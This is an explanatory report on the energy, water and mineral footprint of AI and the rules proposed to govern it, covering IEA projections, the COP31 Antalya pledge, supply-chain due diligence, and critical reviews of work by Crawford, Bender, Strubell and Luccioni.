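# AI's energy, water and mineral footprint as a governance issue: what researchers found and what rules they call for

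## What AI's footprint includes and what kinds of rule could govern it

The environmental footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) is the energy, water, minerals and land used to build and run AI systems, and the greenhouse gases and waste this produces. Most of it comes from data centres, where companies train and run AI models on servers, and from the power stations, factories and mines that supply them. Between 2018 and 2023, a handful of essays, books and papers made this footprint a public issue, and by 2026 national governments, local campaigners and a UN climate conference had taken it up.

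Few of these authors were environmental scientists. Emma Strubell, Timnit Gebru, Sasha Luccioni and Shaolei Ren came from computer science and engineering, Emily Bender from linguistics, Kate Crawford from the social study of technology, and Vladan Joler from design and media art.

### From the mine to the scrapyard

An AI system's life cycle consists of mining, chip and server manufacture, training, use and disposal. Mining companies use diesel, electricity, water and land to extract copper, cobalt, rare earths and the quartz from which refiners make silicon. These companies and the smelters hold the figures, and a firm that runs a chatbot is separated from them by several contracts. Because smelters mix ore from many mines, even a diligent buyer may be unable to find out which mine supplied the copper in a given server.

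Chip factories use a lot of electricity and very pure water, along with gases that can warm the climate far more than the same mass of carbon dioxide. Chipmakers know what each production line consumes, but they mostly publish totals for a whole company or site. Analysts add the different gases together as CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They call the energy, water and materials used to make hardware its embodied footprint, and spread it over the hardware's working life. If making a server released 1,500 kilograms of CO2e and the server ran for five years, each year of use would account for 300 kilograms.

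Training is the computation that builds a model, for instance by running thousands of chips for several weeks to process a large body of text. Inference is the computation that answers each request, such as one reply from a chatbot. Both use electricity and, in many data centres, cooling water. The developer knows how many chips ran and for how long, the data-centre operator reads the electricity and water meters, and the grid company knows which power stations were running at the time. A corporation that is both developer and operator can combine nearly all of this information, but outsiders cannot. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) note in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, a survey of national AI rules, that operators do not release the data needed to tell AI work from everything else their servers do.

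AI servers soon need disposal because operators replace them after a few years. Operators know which servers they retire, but information about what happens to the equipment afterward is held by recyclers and scrap dealers, often in another country.

### How the counting works

Companies sort their impacts into three scopes, using a scheme from greenhouse gas accounting that researchers have since extended to water. Scope 1 covers impacts that arise at the data centre itself, such as the exhaust of a backup diesel generator. Scope 2 covers impacts from generating its electricity, such as the CO2 from a gas-fired power station on the grid. Scope 3 covers impacts from the supply chain, such as the water a factory used to rinse the chips.

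An operator can move an impact across these boundaries without reducing it. Many American developers plan to burn natural gas on their own land rather than keep waiting for a grid connection. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site gas power may serve data centres by 2030. The emissions then count under scope 1 instead of scope 2, and the exhaust is released near the data centre's neighbours. A rule that covered only purchased electricity would miss these emissions.

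Two ratios measure how efficiently a data centre uses energy and water. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that takes in 13 gigawatt-hours to deliver 10 to its computers has a PUE of 1.3, with most of the other 3 going to cooling and electrical losses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres consumed on site for each kilowatt-hour the servers use, so a million litres for a million kilowatt-hours gives a WUE of 1. Neither ratio limits total consumption, so a data centre that doubles in size at the same PUE doubles its electricity use.

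Water figures measure either withdrawal or consumption, which newspapers often confuse. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, and consumption is the part not returned, most of which evaporates. A cooling system that takes 100 litres from a river and returns 30 has withdrawn 100 litres and consumed 70.

### The present scale

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. Its April projection for 2030 was 950 TWh, about 3% of world electricity demand. In November 2026 the agency again said that data centre demand could double by 2030, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Its 2030 projection had risen to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

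Those totals include AI along with everything else data centres do, such as storing photographs, streaming films and processing bank payments. The IEA also has a narrower category, AI-focused data centres, whose electricity use rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. Electricity use by data centres of all kinds grew by 17% in 2025, against 3% for world electricity demand, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Because the narrower category is defined by the type of data centre, it leaves out AI that runs on servers in ordinary ones.

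The same confusion could arise over a comparison that circulated widely in November 2026. A Harvard University study found that the 400 largest data centres in the United States emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark. The Associated Press account, which The Energy Mix carried as *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026), says the emissions date from before the AI boom was fully under way. The figure is therefore a poor guide to AI's share and is probably too low for data centres today.

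AI's energy efficiency has improved very fast, but total energy use has not fallen. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold each year, and calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But more people use AI, and they use it for heavier work. Generating a video or running an agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a short text answer. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and total use grows as a result. The growth in AI use fits this pattern, but new abilities and heavy investment would surely have caused some of it anyway, and the IEA's figures do not separate the causes.

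In its projections, data centres' emissions reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total by then. That share is small, but the burden is very uneven, which helps explain the calls for special rules. Adams and colleagues report that Kenya's government halted a partnership for a large geothermal-powered data centre because the site would have needed nearly a third of the country's current generating capacity.

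### Five instruments, and who could impose them

To frame a measurement in tonnes or litres as a governance issue, a writer has to hold someone responsible, name a harm and propose an instrument, meaning a rule or practice that would change what the responsible party does. In the Kenyan case, the government held the project's partners responsible for the load they would add, the harm was a shortage of power for everyone else, and the instrument was refusal. Much writing on AI's footprint names a harm but leaves the instrument vague, so it is hard to tell what would count as acting on it.

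Professional norms are the mildest kind of rule, and they don't require a law. A research field can expect its members to report how much energy it took to train a model, and journal editors or conference organisers can reject papers that leave this out. But reviewers can't enforce the norm on companies that don't publish their research.

A disclosure rule requires an operator or developer to measure and publish its figures. A country can impose this by law, as the European Union's members have jointly done for the energy use of larger data centres. A buyer can require it by contract, as when a ministry purchasing an AI service asks for the energy used per request. A state or city can demand figures from the sites it hosts, and a treaty could oblige governments to report national totals. Disclosure alone sets no limit on consumption, so a company may comply while its consumption doubles.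 But stronger rules depend on disclosure, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on a quantity that nobody reports.

Performance standards set a minimum efficiency or a maximum impact. Adams and colleagues describe one in Viet Nam, where a prime minister's decision of January 2024 requires newly built data centres to have a PUE below 1.4. Countries and states are the natural bodies to set such limits, though a large buyer can set its own and a treaty could set a common minimum standard. The effect of a standard depends heavily on which quantity it limits. Viet Nam's standard limits waste in cooling and power supply, but still lets a developer build as many efficient data centres as the grid can supply.

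Siting and permit conditions let a city, state or water authority cap how much water a site draws, make the developer pay for new power lines, or refuse the project. Grid operators can also set conditions. The IEA recommends that they explore connecting a data centre sooner if its owner agrees to cut demand when power is short. Beyond Fossil Fuels, a European campaign group that wants to go further, announced in *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) that communities in many European countries would demonstrate on 6 and 7 November for an immediate moratorium on large data centres. Local rules address local harm most directly, especially harm to water supplies, but a developer who dislikes one county's terms can apply to build in another.

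Supply-chain due diligence is a company's duty to find and address harm caused by its suppliers, back to the mine. A city is unlikely to be able to impose this duty, but a country can impose it on firms that are based or sell there, and a big purchaser can demand it by contract. A country can regulate mines on its own territory directly, but a government that only imports finished servers has few ways other than due diligence to affect the start of the life cycle. A treaty would help more here than elsewhere because the supply chain crosses so many borders.

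### What governments have adopted so far

Adams and colleagues examined 135 countries and found that only 36 (27%) had a framework that addresses AI's environmental effects. Six of those frameworks have legal force, and the other 83% are non-binding. The researchers rank environmental effects among the least enforceable areas of AI governance. They also found no government efforts to strengthen communities' right to know what environmental damage a large AI project may do to them.

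Existing frameworks vary in strictness. Panama's Bill 413, which legislators had not yet adopted when the survey appeared, would have institutions that develop AI "strive" to reduce their carbon footprint, wording that would give a court little to enforce. Spain's 2024 AI strategy relies on voluntary certification. A separate Spanish plan for "green algorithms" mainly lays the groundwork for disclosure. It aims to standardise how developers measure energy across design, training and use, and funds tools to help them do it.

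The 27% is based on data that run only to 30 September 2025, so it misses later laws. The researchers also counted only frameworks on AI, but ordinary water permits and pollution laws bind data centres even if they weren't written with AI in mind. The share of countries with some enforceable control over the footprint must therefore be much larger than the survey's six cases suggest, at least for the stages that take place within their borders. These general laws seldom produce a figure for AI specifically.

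### The COP31 pledge

The widest international attempt so far to govern AI's footprint came at COP31, the UN climate conference that Türkiye hosted in Antalya in November 2026. Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which reporters called the "clean AI" pledge, make four commitments, none with a numerical target or deadline: to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, to manage or buy AI responsibly across its life cycle, to support the assessment and reporting of its environmental impacts, and to strengthen finance and technical support for AI that serves climate goals, particularly in developing countries.

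It is not binding, and its signatories affirm that its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". An annex lets governments tick further commitments, which are closer to real policy instruments. One is to progressively ask AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data. Another is to progressively require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. In national law, the first could become a disclosure rule and the second a performance standard, but a government that ticks either box indicates only its "interest and priorities" and may do nothing further.

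The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the pledge with the Turkish presidency and described it more favourably. ITU (2026) cited "measurable actions" and yearly tracking until 2030 that would ensure accountability. The pledge itself only invites signatories to take stock of collective progress at each year's conference, with no penalty for those who have made none. World Resources Institute, a research organisation, had already called for accountability in the title of its October statement, *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). ITU's international guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint may be a more solid contribution, because disclosure is of little use if each company measures differently.

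On the morning of the launch, 16 November, Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, announced 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). He also cited a national plan, firmer than the pledge, for at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources.

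The pledge soon had 90 endorsements, but only nine came from countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Those nine were South Korea and eight small states. Alibaba of China was the only large technology company to sign. Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not answer the reporters' questions. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The United States government did not attend the conference. The companies and the country with the most data centres therefore made no commitment under the pledge, even though it was not legally binding. ITU will keep the pledge open for signature until COP32, at the end of 2027.

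## Minerals and unequal harm: Crawford, Joler and "Stochastic Parrots"

Mining is the stage of AI's life cycle farthest from its users and the hardest for outsiders to measure. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) examined it through one product, Amazon's Echo, a small speaker that answers spoken requests using the company's AI assistant, Alexa. Their essay accompanies a very large diagram of everything needed to make the speaker work.

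### One speaker, from ore to waste

Crawford and Joler use "extraction" to describe how companies take materials from the ground, labour from workers, and data from users to run a large AI system. They insist on studying the three together. An Echo owner, for example, buys a device, supplies voice recordings that Amazon can use for training, and gives free feedback by rewording a question Alexa misunderstood.

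From left to right, the map follows the device from its birth in mines, smelters and factories, through its life in a home connected to Amazon's data centres, to its death in a waste dump. Each stage of production is a triangle, adapted from Karl Marx, that joins workers, their materials and tools, and what they make. Miners produce ore, smelter workers turn it into metal, and factory workers turn the metal into components. Because each product contains all the earlier work, Crawford and Joler compare the chain to a Sierpinski triangle, a figure in which smaller triangles nest inside larger ones. The miner belongs to the smallest triangle, and the largest is Amazon, with Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, at the top.

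A scale of monthly pay runs down one side of the map, with Congolese miners and Indian e-waste workers near the bottom and American executives near the top. Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International's finding that cobalt miners in Congo, some of them young children, earned about a dollar a day. They calculate that a child would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day of early 2018. The arithmetic is right, but Bezos's "income" here is mostly the rising value of his shares in Amazon as a whole. Amnesty was also writing about cobalt for batteries, and the Echo plugs into the wall unless its owner adds a battery base. The comparison conveys inequality vividly, but it doesn't show how much of the miners' hardship is due to the Echo.

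Crawford and Joler's best evidence shows how little companies know about their own suppliers. Intel took more than four years to make sure that its microprocessors contained no Congolese tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. They add that Intel had over 19,000 suppliers in more than 100 countries. Only some of these can have handled tantalum, since the number includes firms that provided packaging, transport and factory machinery. But tracing the metal is still difficult, partly because smelters melt recycled metal in with the ore. Intel did eventually succeed for this one metal, which suggests that a large buyer can trace its supplies if it has a strong enough reason to.

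### The lithium claims

The essay's numbers are less reliable than its account of supply chains. As a historical parallel, Crawford and Joler describe gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated Victorian telegraph cables, and write that one ton of it took around 900,000 trees. By their own figures, a tree gave about 300 grams and the first transatlantic cable used 250 tons. One ton would therefore have taken about 3,300 trees, and 900,000 is roughly right for the whole cable.

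They also write, citing a 2010 article, that the Salar de Uyuni, a salt flat in Bolivia, holds 50% to 70% of the world's lithium reserves. Geologists distinguish resources, deposits that someone might one day mine, from reserves, the part that companies can extract profitably now. According to the US Geological Survey's country profile *Bolivia*, the country had no identified lithium reserves in 2024 but had 23 million tons of resources. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, the survey's annual summary for the metal, puts world resources at about 150 million tons, which gives Bolivia around 15%.

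Bolivia is also a poor example of the damage lithium mining has done so far. USGS lists no lithium in its table of Bolivian mineral production for 2020 to 2024, and the large Russian and Chinese plants agreed in 2024 were still to be built. Chile and Argentina, which the essay also mentions, would be better examples, since together they mined about 79,000 tons in 2025, over a quarter of world output.

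Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) extended the argument from one smart speaker to the whole industry. Its first chapter, "Earth", begins with a journey to a lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada, then covers tin mining in Indonesia and the toxic waste from rare-earth refining in Inner Mongolia. It connects these places to the data centres that use so much electricity, and treats AI as an extractive industry. At a public event about the book, Crawford warned that the world could run out of lithium as early as 2040 if consumption habits did not change (Parsons, *Mining More Than Data*, 2021).

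The world now looks very unlikely to run out of lithium by 2040. Jaskula puts world reserves at 37 million tons and 2025 production at 290,000 tons. The IEA expects lithium demand to more than triple by 2040 under governments' stated policies. If mining rose steadily to 900,000 tons a year by then, companies would extract about 9 million tons in total, a quarter of today's reserves. Reserves also grow as companies explore. Copper reserves are more than 3.5 times their 1970 level, according to the USGS (2026), even though miners have since dug up far more than the 1970 figure. Lithium could still run short for a few years if new mines open too slowly, and a plentiful supply would not help people whose water a mine pollutes.

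### How much mining belongs to AI?

Batteries account for 88% of lithium use, and the main growth is in electric cars and grid storage. Most metals in AI hardware are likewise needed for phones, cars and power lines, so an analyst has to decide how much of the mining to assign to AI.

One method compares the metal that data centres will need with world demand. An IEA forecast, reported in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, implies that data centre growth will require 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, about 2% of all copper demand in 2024. The share is also 2% for silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, a metal used in some chips. These figures include data centres that do no AI work. Refiners get gallium mainly as a by-product of making aluminium and zinc, so even a sharp rise in demand might not lead to any new mines.

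The other method starts from the hardware. An analyst divides the metal in one graphics card, the type of processor that does most AI computation, by the card's working life in hours, then multiplies the result by the hours of card time a training run used. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open language models for Portuguese, assumes that cards last three years and assigns 0.307 kilograms of copper to ten training runs. This tiny amount covers only the metal inside the cards, not the rest of the servers, the building's wiring or the rock that miners moved to reach the ore.

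Outsiders don't know how long most well-known models took to train. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) draws on a database of notable AI systems in which only 15% of entries give both the training time and the number of graphics cards. For the others, the researchers had to infer the training time from the total computation, assuming that the cards run at 27% of their peak speed.

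Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, used a related approach to study 174 Nvidia cards released between 2013 and 2024. Estimated emissions from making a card rose over the period, while metal depletion, weighted by each metal's rarity, stayed mostly flat. The metals finding is less reliable than the emissions finding because over 99% of the metal total comes from a fixed amount that the model assigns to every card's casing, heat sink and circuit board, based on a single Nvidia product. The flat trend is therefore close to an assumption. Morand and colleagues want manufacturers to publish better data and design hardware to last, and suggest that policy intervention may be necessary.

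Neither method shows where the harm occurred, and some writers ignore this limitation. The policy paper *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* describes Congolese cobalt as essential for powering AI hardware. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, especially for cars and consumer electronics, so AI is probably responsible for only a small part of the damage around those mines.

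### What Crawford proposed

Crawford and Joler offer the map in *Anatomy of an AI System* as a way to begin seeing the system, and they propose no law or other measure to change it. They doubt that disclosure would achieve much, arguing that it will leave the balance of power as it is unless users have genuine alternatives and companies must answer for what they do.

The conclusion of *Atlas of AI* is more political but hardly more specific. Crawford calls for a "politics of refusal", in which people reject harmful uses of AI, and for an alliance of movements for climate justice, labour rights, racial justice and data protection. Her examples include campaigns against facial recognition and predictive policing. She recommends no statute on mines, supply chains or data centres.

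The broad idea of extraction may be part of the reason. In *Is data material?*, Pieper (2025) objects that scholars who study the materials behind AI tend to fold data into older categories such as resources, energy and labour time, which he finds unnecessarily limiting. Calling both mining and data collection "extraction" also does not help lawmakers write rules for either. A mine uses up its ore and leaves waste behind, while a company can copy a voice recording without taking it away from the speaker, so lawmakers need pollution limits for the mine and privacy rules for the recording.

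Crawford was much more concrete in a February 2024 *Nature* article. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI's environmental costs are "closely guarded corporate secrets," scientist criticizes*, Crawford argued for making models efficient rather than counting on future technologies such as nuclear fusion. Crawford also asked companies to report their energy and water use, run on renewable energy and accept independent audits, and wanted legislators to set energy and water benchmarks and make environmental reporting and impact assessments compulsory. These proposals are disclosure rules and the beginnings of performance standards, and none of them deals with minerals. A 2025 paper on rebound effects that Crawford wrote with Luccioni and Strubell also gives reason to doubt that efficiency will be enough.

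The article discussed the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill that Senator Edward Markey and colleagues had just introduced in the US Congress. It would have ordered a federal study of AI's environmental effects and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop measurement standards and a voluntary reporting system. Crawford welcomed the bill as a start but argued that voluntary measures rarely produce lasting accountability. The bill never left committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

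### Who pays and who benefits

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues focused on people harmed by climate change rather than on miners. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a language model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about biased training data and misleading text, but its environmental argument comes first. They argue that training large models uses a lot of energy, and that climate change first harms marginalised people, who get little benefit from the models. They therefore want researchers to weigh the environmental impact of a model before building it.

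"Stochastic Parrots" relies on Strubell's estimates of the energy used in training, including one for an unusually energy-intensive search procedure that few developers would run. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that answering requests may in the long run use far more energy than training, in which case a model that takes a lot of energy to train but little to run could be the better choice.

"Stochastic Parrots" uses the Maldives, "likely to be underwater by 2100", and the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan in 2020 as its examples of climate harm. The general claim that poor communities suffer first has strong support, but the examples are weaker. Sudan's floods had several causes, and the paper cites no study of how much climate change contributed. Rising seas also affect low-lying islands in more complicated ways than the Maldives prediction suggests, although flooding and salty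 groundwater could make them hard to live on well before they disappear. AI's emissions are a very small part of the world total, but the same is true of almost every industry, so a small share doesn't excuse any of them.

The claim about benefits is the most dated. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for Maldivians and Sudanese people to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or Sudanese Arabic. That unfairness has lessened but remains. Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022, and today's large multilingual chatbots can handle both languages to some extent, though probably less well than English. Smaller teams also build models for other languages, as *Tucano 2 Cool* shows for Portuguese. But a usable chatbot is little compensation for a flooded home, and people who can't afford a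 device or a connection can't use one.

In "Stochastic Parrots," Bender and colleagues consider the objection that abandoning larger models might hurt deaf people, a group their argument is meant to protect, because these models have improved the speech recognition used for captions. They reply that researchers should look for other ways to improve captions and, if large models prove essential, find ways to limit the models' harms.

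"Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers estimate financial and environmental costs at the outset, report the energy they use and count efficiency as a measure of success. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. These are professional norms, and the paper gives no threshold at which the costs would be too high. Its only contribution on regulation is an open question about the misuse of generated text. The remedy falls short of the argument, because people in the Maldives have no say in a research team's planning, and a company can read the advice and build the model anyway.

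### What mineral laws already require

Mineral law is older than this debate and in some ways stricter than anything these authors proposed. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, applies to companies listed in the United States whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. They must find out whether the metal came from Congo or a neighbouring country and, if it may have, investigate the supply chain and publish a report. Intel's search for the source of its tantalum is the kind of work the law requires. But companies may keep buying the metal as long as they report it, and in 2017 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, said they would not recommend action against firms that skipped the full investigation. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

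Since 2021, the EU's conflict minerals regulation has covered the same four metals when they come from conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. It goes further than disclosure by requiring importers to check their suppliers and address the risks they find. However, it applies only to ores and unworked metals, so a company that imports finished servers containing tantalum has no duties under it.

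Both laws were written to address armed conflict and human rights abuses. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, also links all four metals to environmental harm, which neither law directly addresses. The laws don't cover cobalt, lithium, copper or rare earths, even though mining for these can also involve abuse. *Corporate Accountability and Supply Chains of Minerals*, from the Jesuits' social justice office (SJES), cites research in which 51 of 103 major producers of minerals for clean energy faced allegations of human rights abuse.

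The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to what *Anatomy of an AI System* seems to call for. It covers any mineral, includes pollution as well as human rights, and can extend through a company's suppliers to the mine. It also avoids having to decide how much mining to attribute to AI, because each company is responsible for what it buys, regardless of its share of world demand.

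EU lawmakers narrowed the directive before it took effect. The 2024 version would have applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Amendments adopted in early 2026 raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. The directive also covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover, which should include the largest American cloud providers but leaves out many smaller AI developers. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029, by which time operators will have replaced many of the AI servers they are installing now.

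## Energy: from Strubell's training estimates to Luccioni's ratings

Electricity is easier to trace than ore, because anyone who runs an AI model can measure the power it draws. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) used such measurements to make the first widely read estimates of the carbon emissions from training a language model. They wanted colleagues who were competing for small gains in accuracy to see how much those gains added to emissions. Most of their argument has held up, although their most famous figure was badly wrong.

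### How Strubell reached the "five cars" figure

The team ran each model on its own graphics cards for up to a day and sampled the power use. It then looked up how long the model's developers had trained it, and on what hardware, and applied two formulas:

energy (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × total watts ÷ 1,000

emissions (pounds of CO2e) = 0.954 × energy

Total watts is the combined power draw of the graphics cards, main processors and memory. The multiplier 1.58 is the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of data centres in 2018, and generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States emits an average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide.

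The Transformer is a 2017 translation model whose design underlies most of today's chatbots. Its developers trained the large version for 84 hours on eight GPUs, and the whole system drew about 1,515 watts. Strubell and colleagues estimate that this training used 201 kWh and emitted 192 pounds of CO2e, about a tenth of what they count for one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco.

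They also estimated the energy use and emissions of an architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of variations on a model's design. Google researchers had used one to improve the Transformer and reported a total of 979 million training steps. The large Transformer had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps, so at the same speed the search would take 274,120 hours. That works out to 656,347 kWh and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e. An average American car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, which is why many later headlines compared the search to "five cars".

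### The correction, and what survives it

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), who had run the search, published their own figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They explained that they had tested candidates on a smaller task. It used the small Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computation per step, and processed an eighth as much text at each step. With those corrections the formulas give 33,544 pounds, so the original estimate was 18.7 times too high. They then replaced the average American data centre in the calculation with the Georgia one Google had used, and the standard graphics cards with Google's own chips. This reduced the figure to 7,096 pounds, 88 times lower than the first estimate and about one-eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions.

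Only a factor of 18.7 in the 88-fold gap comes from a misunderstanding by Strubell and colleagues, though people often quote the whole gap as their error. The rest reflects Google's better equipment, since they had set out to model an average site. Patterson and colleagues accept part of the blame for the misunderstanding, because Google's original paper had scattered the necessary details over several subsections. They are harder on the press, which often presented the search's emissions as those of training one model. Developers run such a search once and can reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the improved design in a single later chatbot saved 15 times what the search had emitted.

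For ordinary training, Strubell's estimate was too low. Patterson and colleagues measured higher power use and put the large Transformer at 316 kWh instead of 201. They also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Assuming average American electricity, that emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost ten times what a car emits over its lifetime.

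Strubell's least quoted result, that developing a model can emit far more carbon than training the final version, may hold up best. The team went through the logs of a language-analysis program that Strubell had helped to develop. Training the final model once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days and emitted 78,468 pounds. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern at OpenAI, where final training runs used an estimated 5.7% of the 2024 computing budget and other research and development used 64.5%. A rule that covers only the final run would miss most of the energy that goes into making a model.

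### Advice to researchers and funders

Despite the word "policy" in its title, Strubell's paper proposes no regulation. It makes three recommendations:

- Researchers should report how long a model took to train, on what hardware, and how much its accuracy depends on settings that developers have to find by trial and error.
- Funding agencies should build shared computing centres for academics. Buying the hardware for the case study would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting it.
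- Companies and universities should give priority to efficient algorithms and hardware.

The first and third are professional norms, and the second is a request for public money, mainly to make things fairer between rich and poor laboratories. Although the two teams disagreed about an estimate, they largely agreed on what to do. Patterson and colleagues endorsed the reporting norm and agreed that reviewers should count efficiency as a merit.

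Patterson was more optimistic about the trend. A sequel, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), calculated that good practice could cut the emissions of training a Transformer-quality translation model 65-fold within two years. But developers used the gains to train much larger models, and the 2025 study of notable AI systems described earlier found that the impacts of training were still rising.

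### Luccioni's turn from training to use

Luccioni began with training too. In 2022 she and two colleagues studied BLOOM, an open language model about as large as GPT-3. An international group of researchers had trained it in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Luccioni and her colleagues estimated that the power used for computation emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2e. The total rose to 50.5 tonnes when they included manufacturing the hardware and the energy it used while idle.

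A company trains a model once but may run it, a step called inference, billions of times. Patterson and colleagues had cited an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80% to 90% of the computing workload, but they studied training mainly because it was easier to isolate. In "Power Hungry Processing" (2023), Luccioni, Strubell and Yacine Jernite measured inference directly by running 88 models on ten tasks. Generating an image took far more energy than classifying a text, and general-purpose models used much more than models built for a single task.

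They could only test models that anyone can download. For the rest, the public depends on what companies choose to reveal. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have become less open as their models have grown. It also says the lack of data leads to misinformation, because journalists and scientists repeat rough estimates without the assumptions behind them. Strubell, a co-author, had seen the comparison of training emissions to those of five cars repeated in this way.

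Estimates of how much energy ChatGPT uses per request are very uncertain. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put a typical request at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), a figure that a Hugging Face article questioned, citing a lack of transparency. Ebert and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 18 Wh for a medium-length answer from GPT-5, a later model. If each of ChatGPT's estimated 2.5 billion daily requests used 18 Wh, the service would need as much electricity as 1.5 million American homes. At 0.34 Wh, it would need as much as 30,000 homes. The two figures describe different models and perhaps different kinds of request, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this explains.

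### Stars for AI models

In February 2025 Luccioni and partners launched AI Energy Score, a rating scheme modelled on the energy labels of refrigerators. They presented it in Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). Hugging Face, where Luccioni worked, is a company that hosts open AI models. The scheme covers ten tasks, such as generating text, captioning images and recognising speech. For each task, the team assembled 1,000 queries from three existing datasets. A model processes the full set ten times, and its score is the average energy per run.

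Every official test uses the same hardware, Nvidia's H100 graphics card, and the score counts only the card's energy, not that of the main processor, memory or cooling. The model also handles one query at a time, whereas commercial services save energy by processing many together. These choices make models comparable, but a buyer can't calculate an electricity bill from the score.

Models then receive one to five stars, with five for the most efficient. The documentation describes this step in two ways that do not agree. In one description, the team divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. In the other, the fifth of the models that use the least energy get five stars, the next fifth get four, and so on. Five invented models show the difference:

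| Invented model | Wh per 1,000 queries | Stars by equal energy bands | Stars by fifths of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 110 | 1 | 1 |

The range here is 100 Wh, so each band is 20 Wh wide and the first four models all fall into the best band. Model D uses twice as much energy as A but still earns five stars, because E's high energy use widens the bands. The public leaderboard appears to use equal bands. Its five small reasoning models have 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1 stars, as they would with equal bands, whereas dividing the models into fifths would put one at each level.

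### Thirty times or a hundred?

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's *AI Energy Score v2* added reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to the leaderboard in December 2025. The tests covered 40 open models, according to The Star's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (2025). That article and Bloomberg's article of the same title (2025) put the average energy use of reasoning models at 100 times that of models without reasoning or with it switched off. Fortune (2025) ran nearly the same text but gave the figure as 30 times. The project's own figure is also 30, and Luccioni and Gamazaychikov repeat it in their 2026 paper with Ebert.

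Five small models appear on the AI Energy Score leaderboard both with and without reasoning, and reasoning increased their energy use by between 46-fold and almost 700-fold. All five increases are above the 30-fold average, so that average must depend heavily on the larger models or on how the team calculated it. Energy use rose mainly because reasoning models produced 300 to 800 times as much text.

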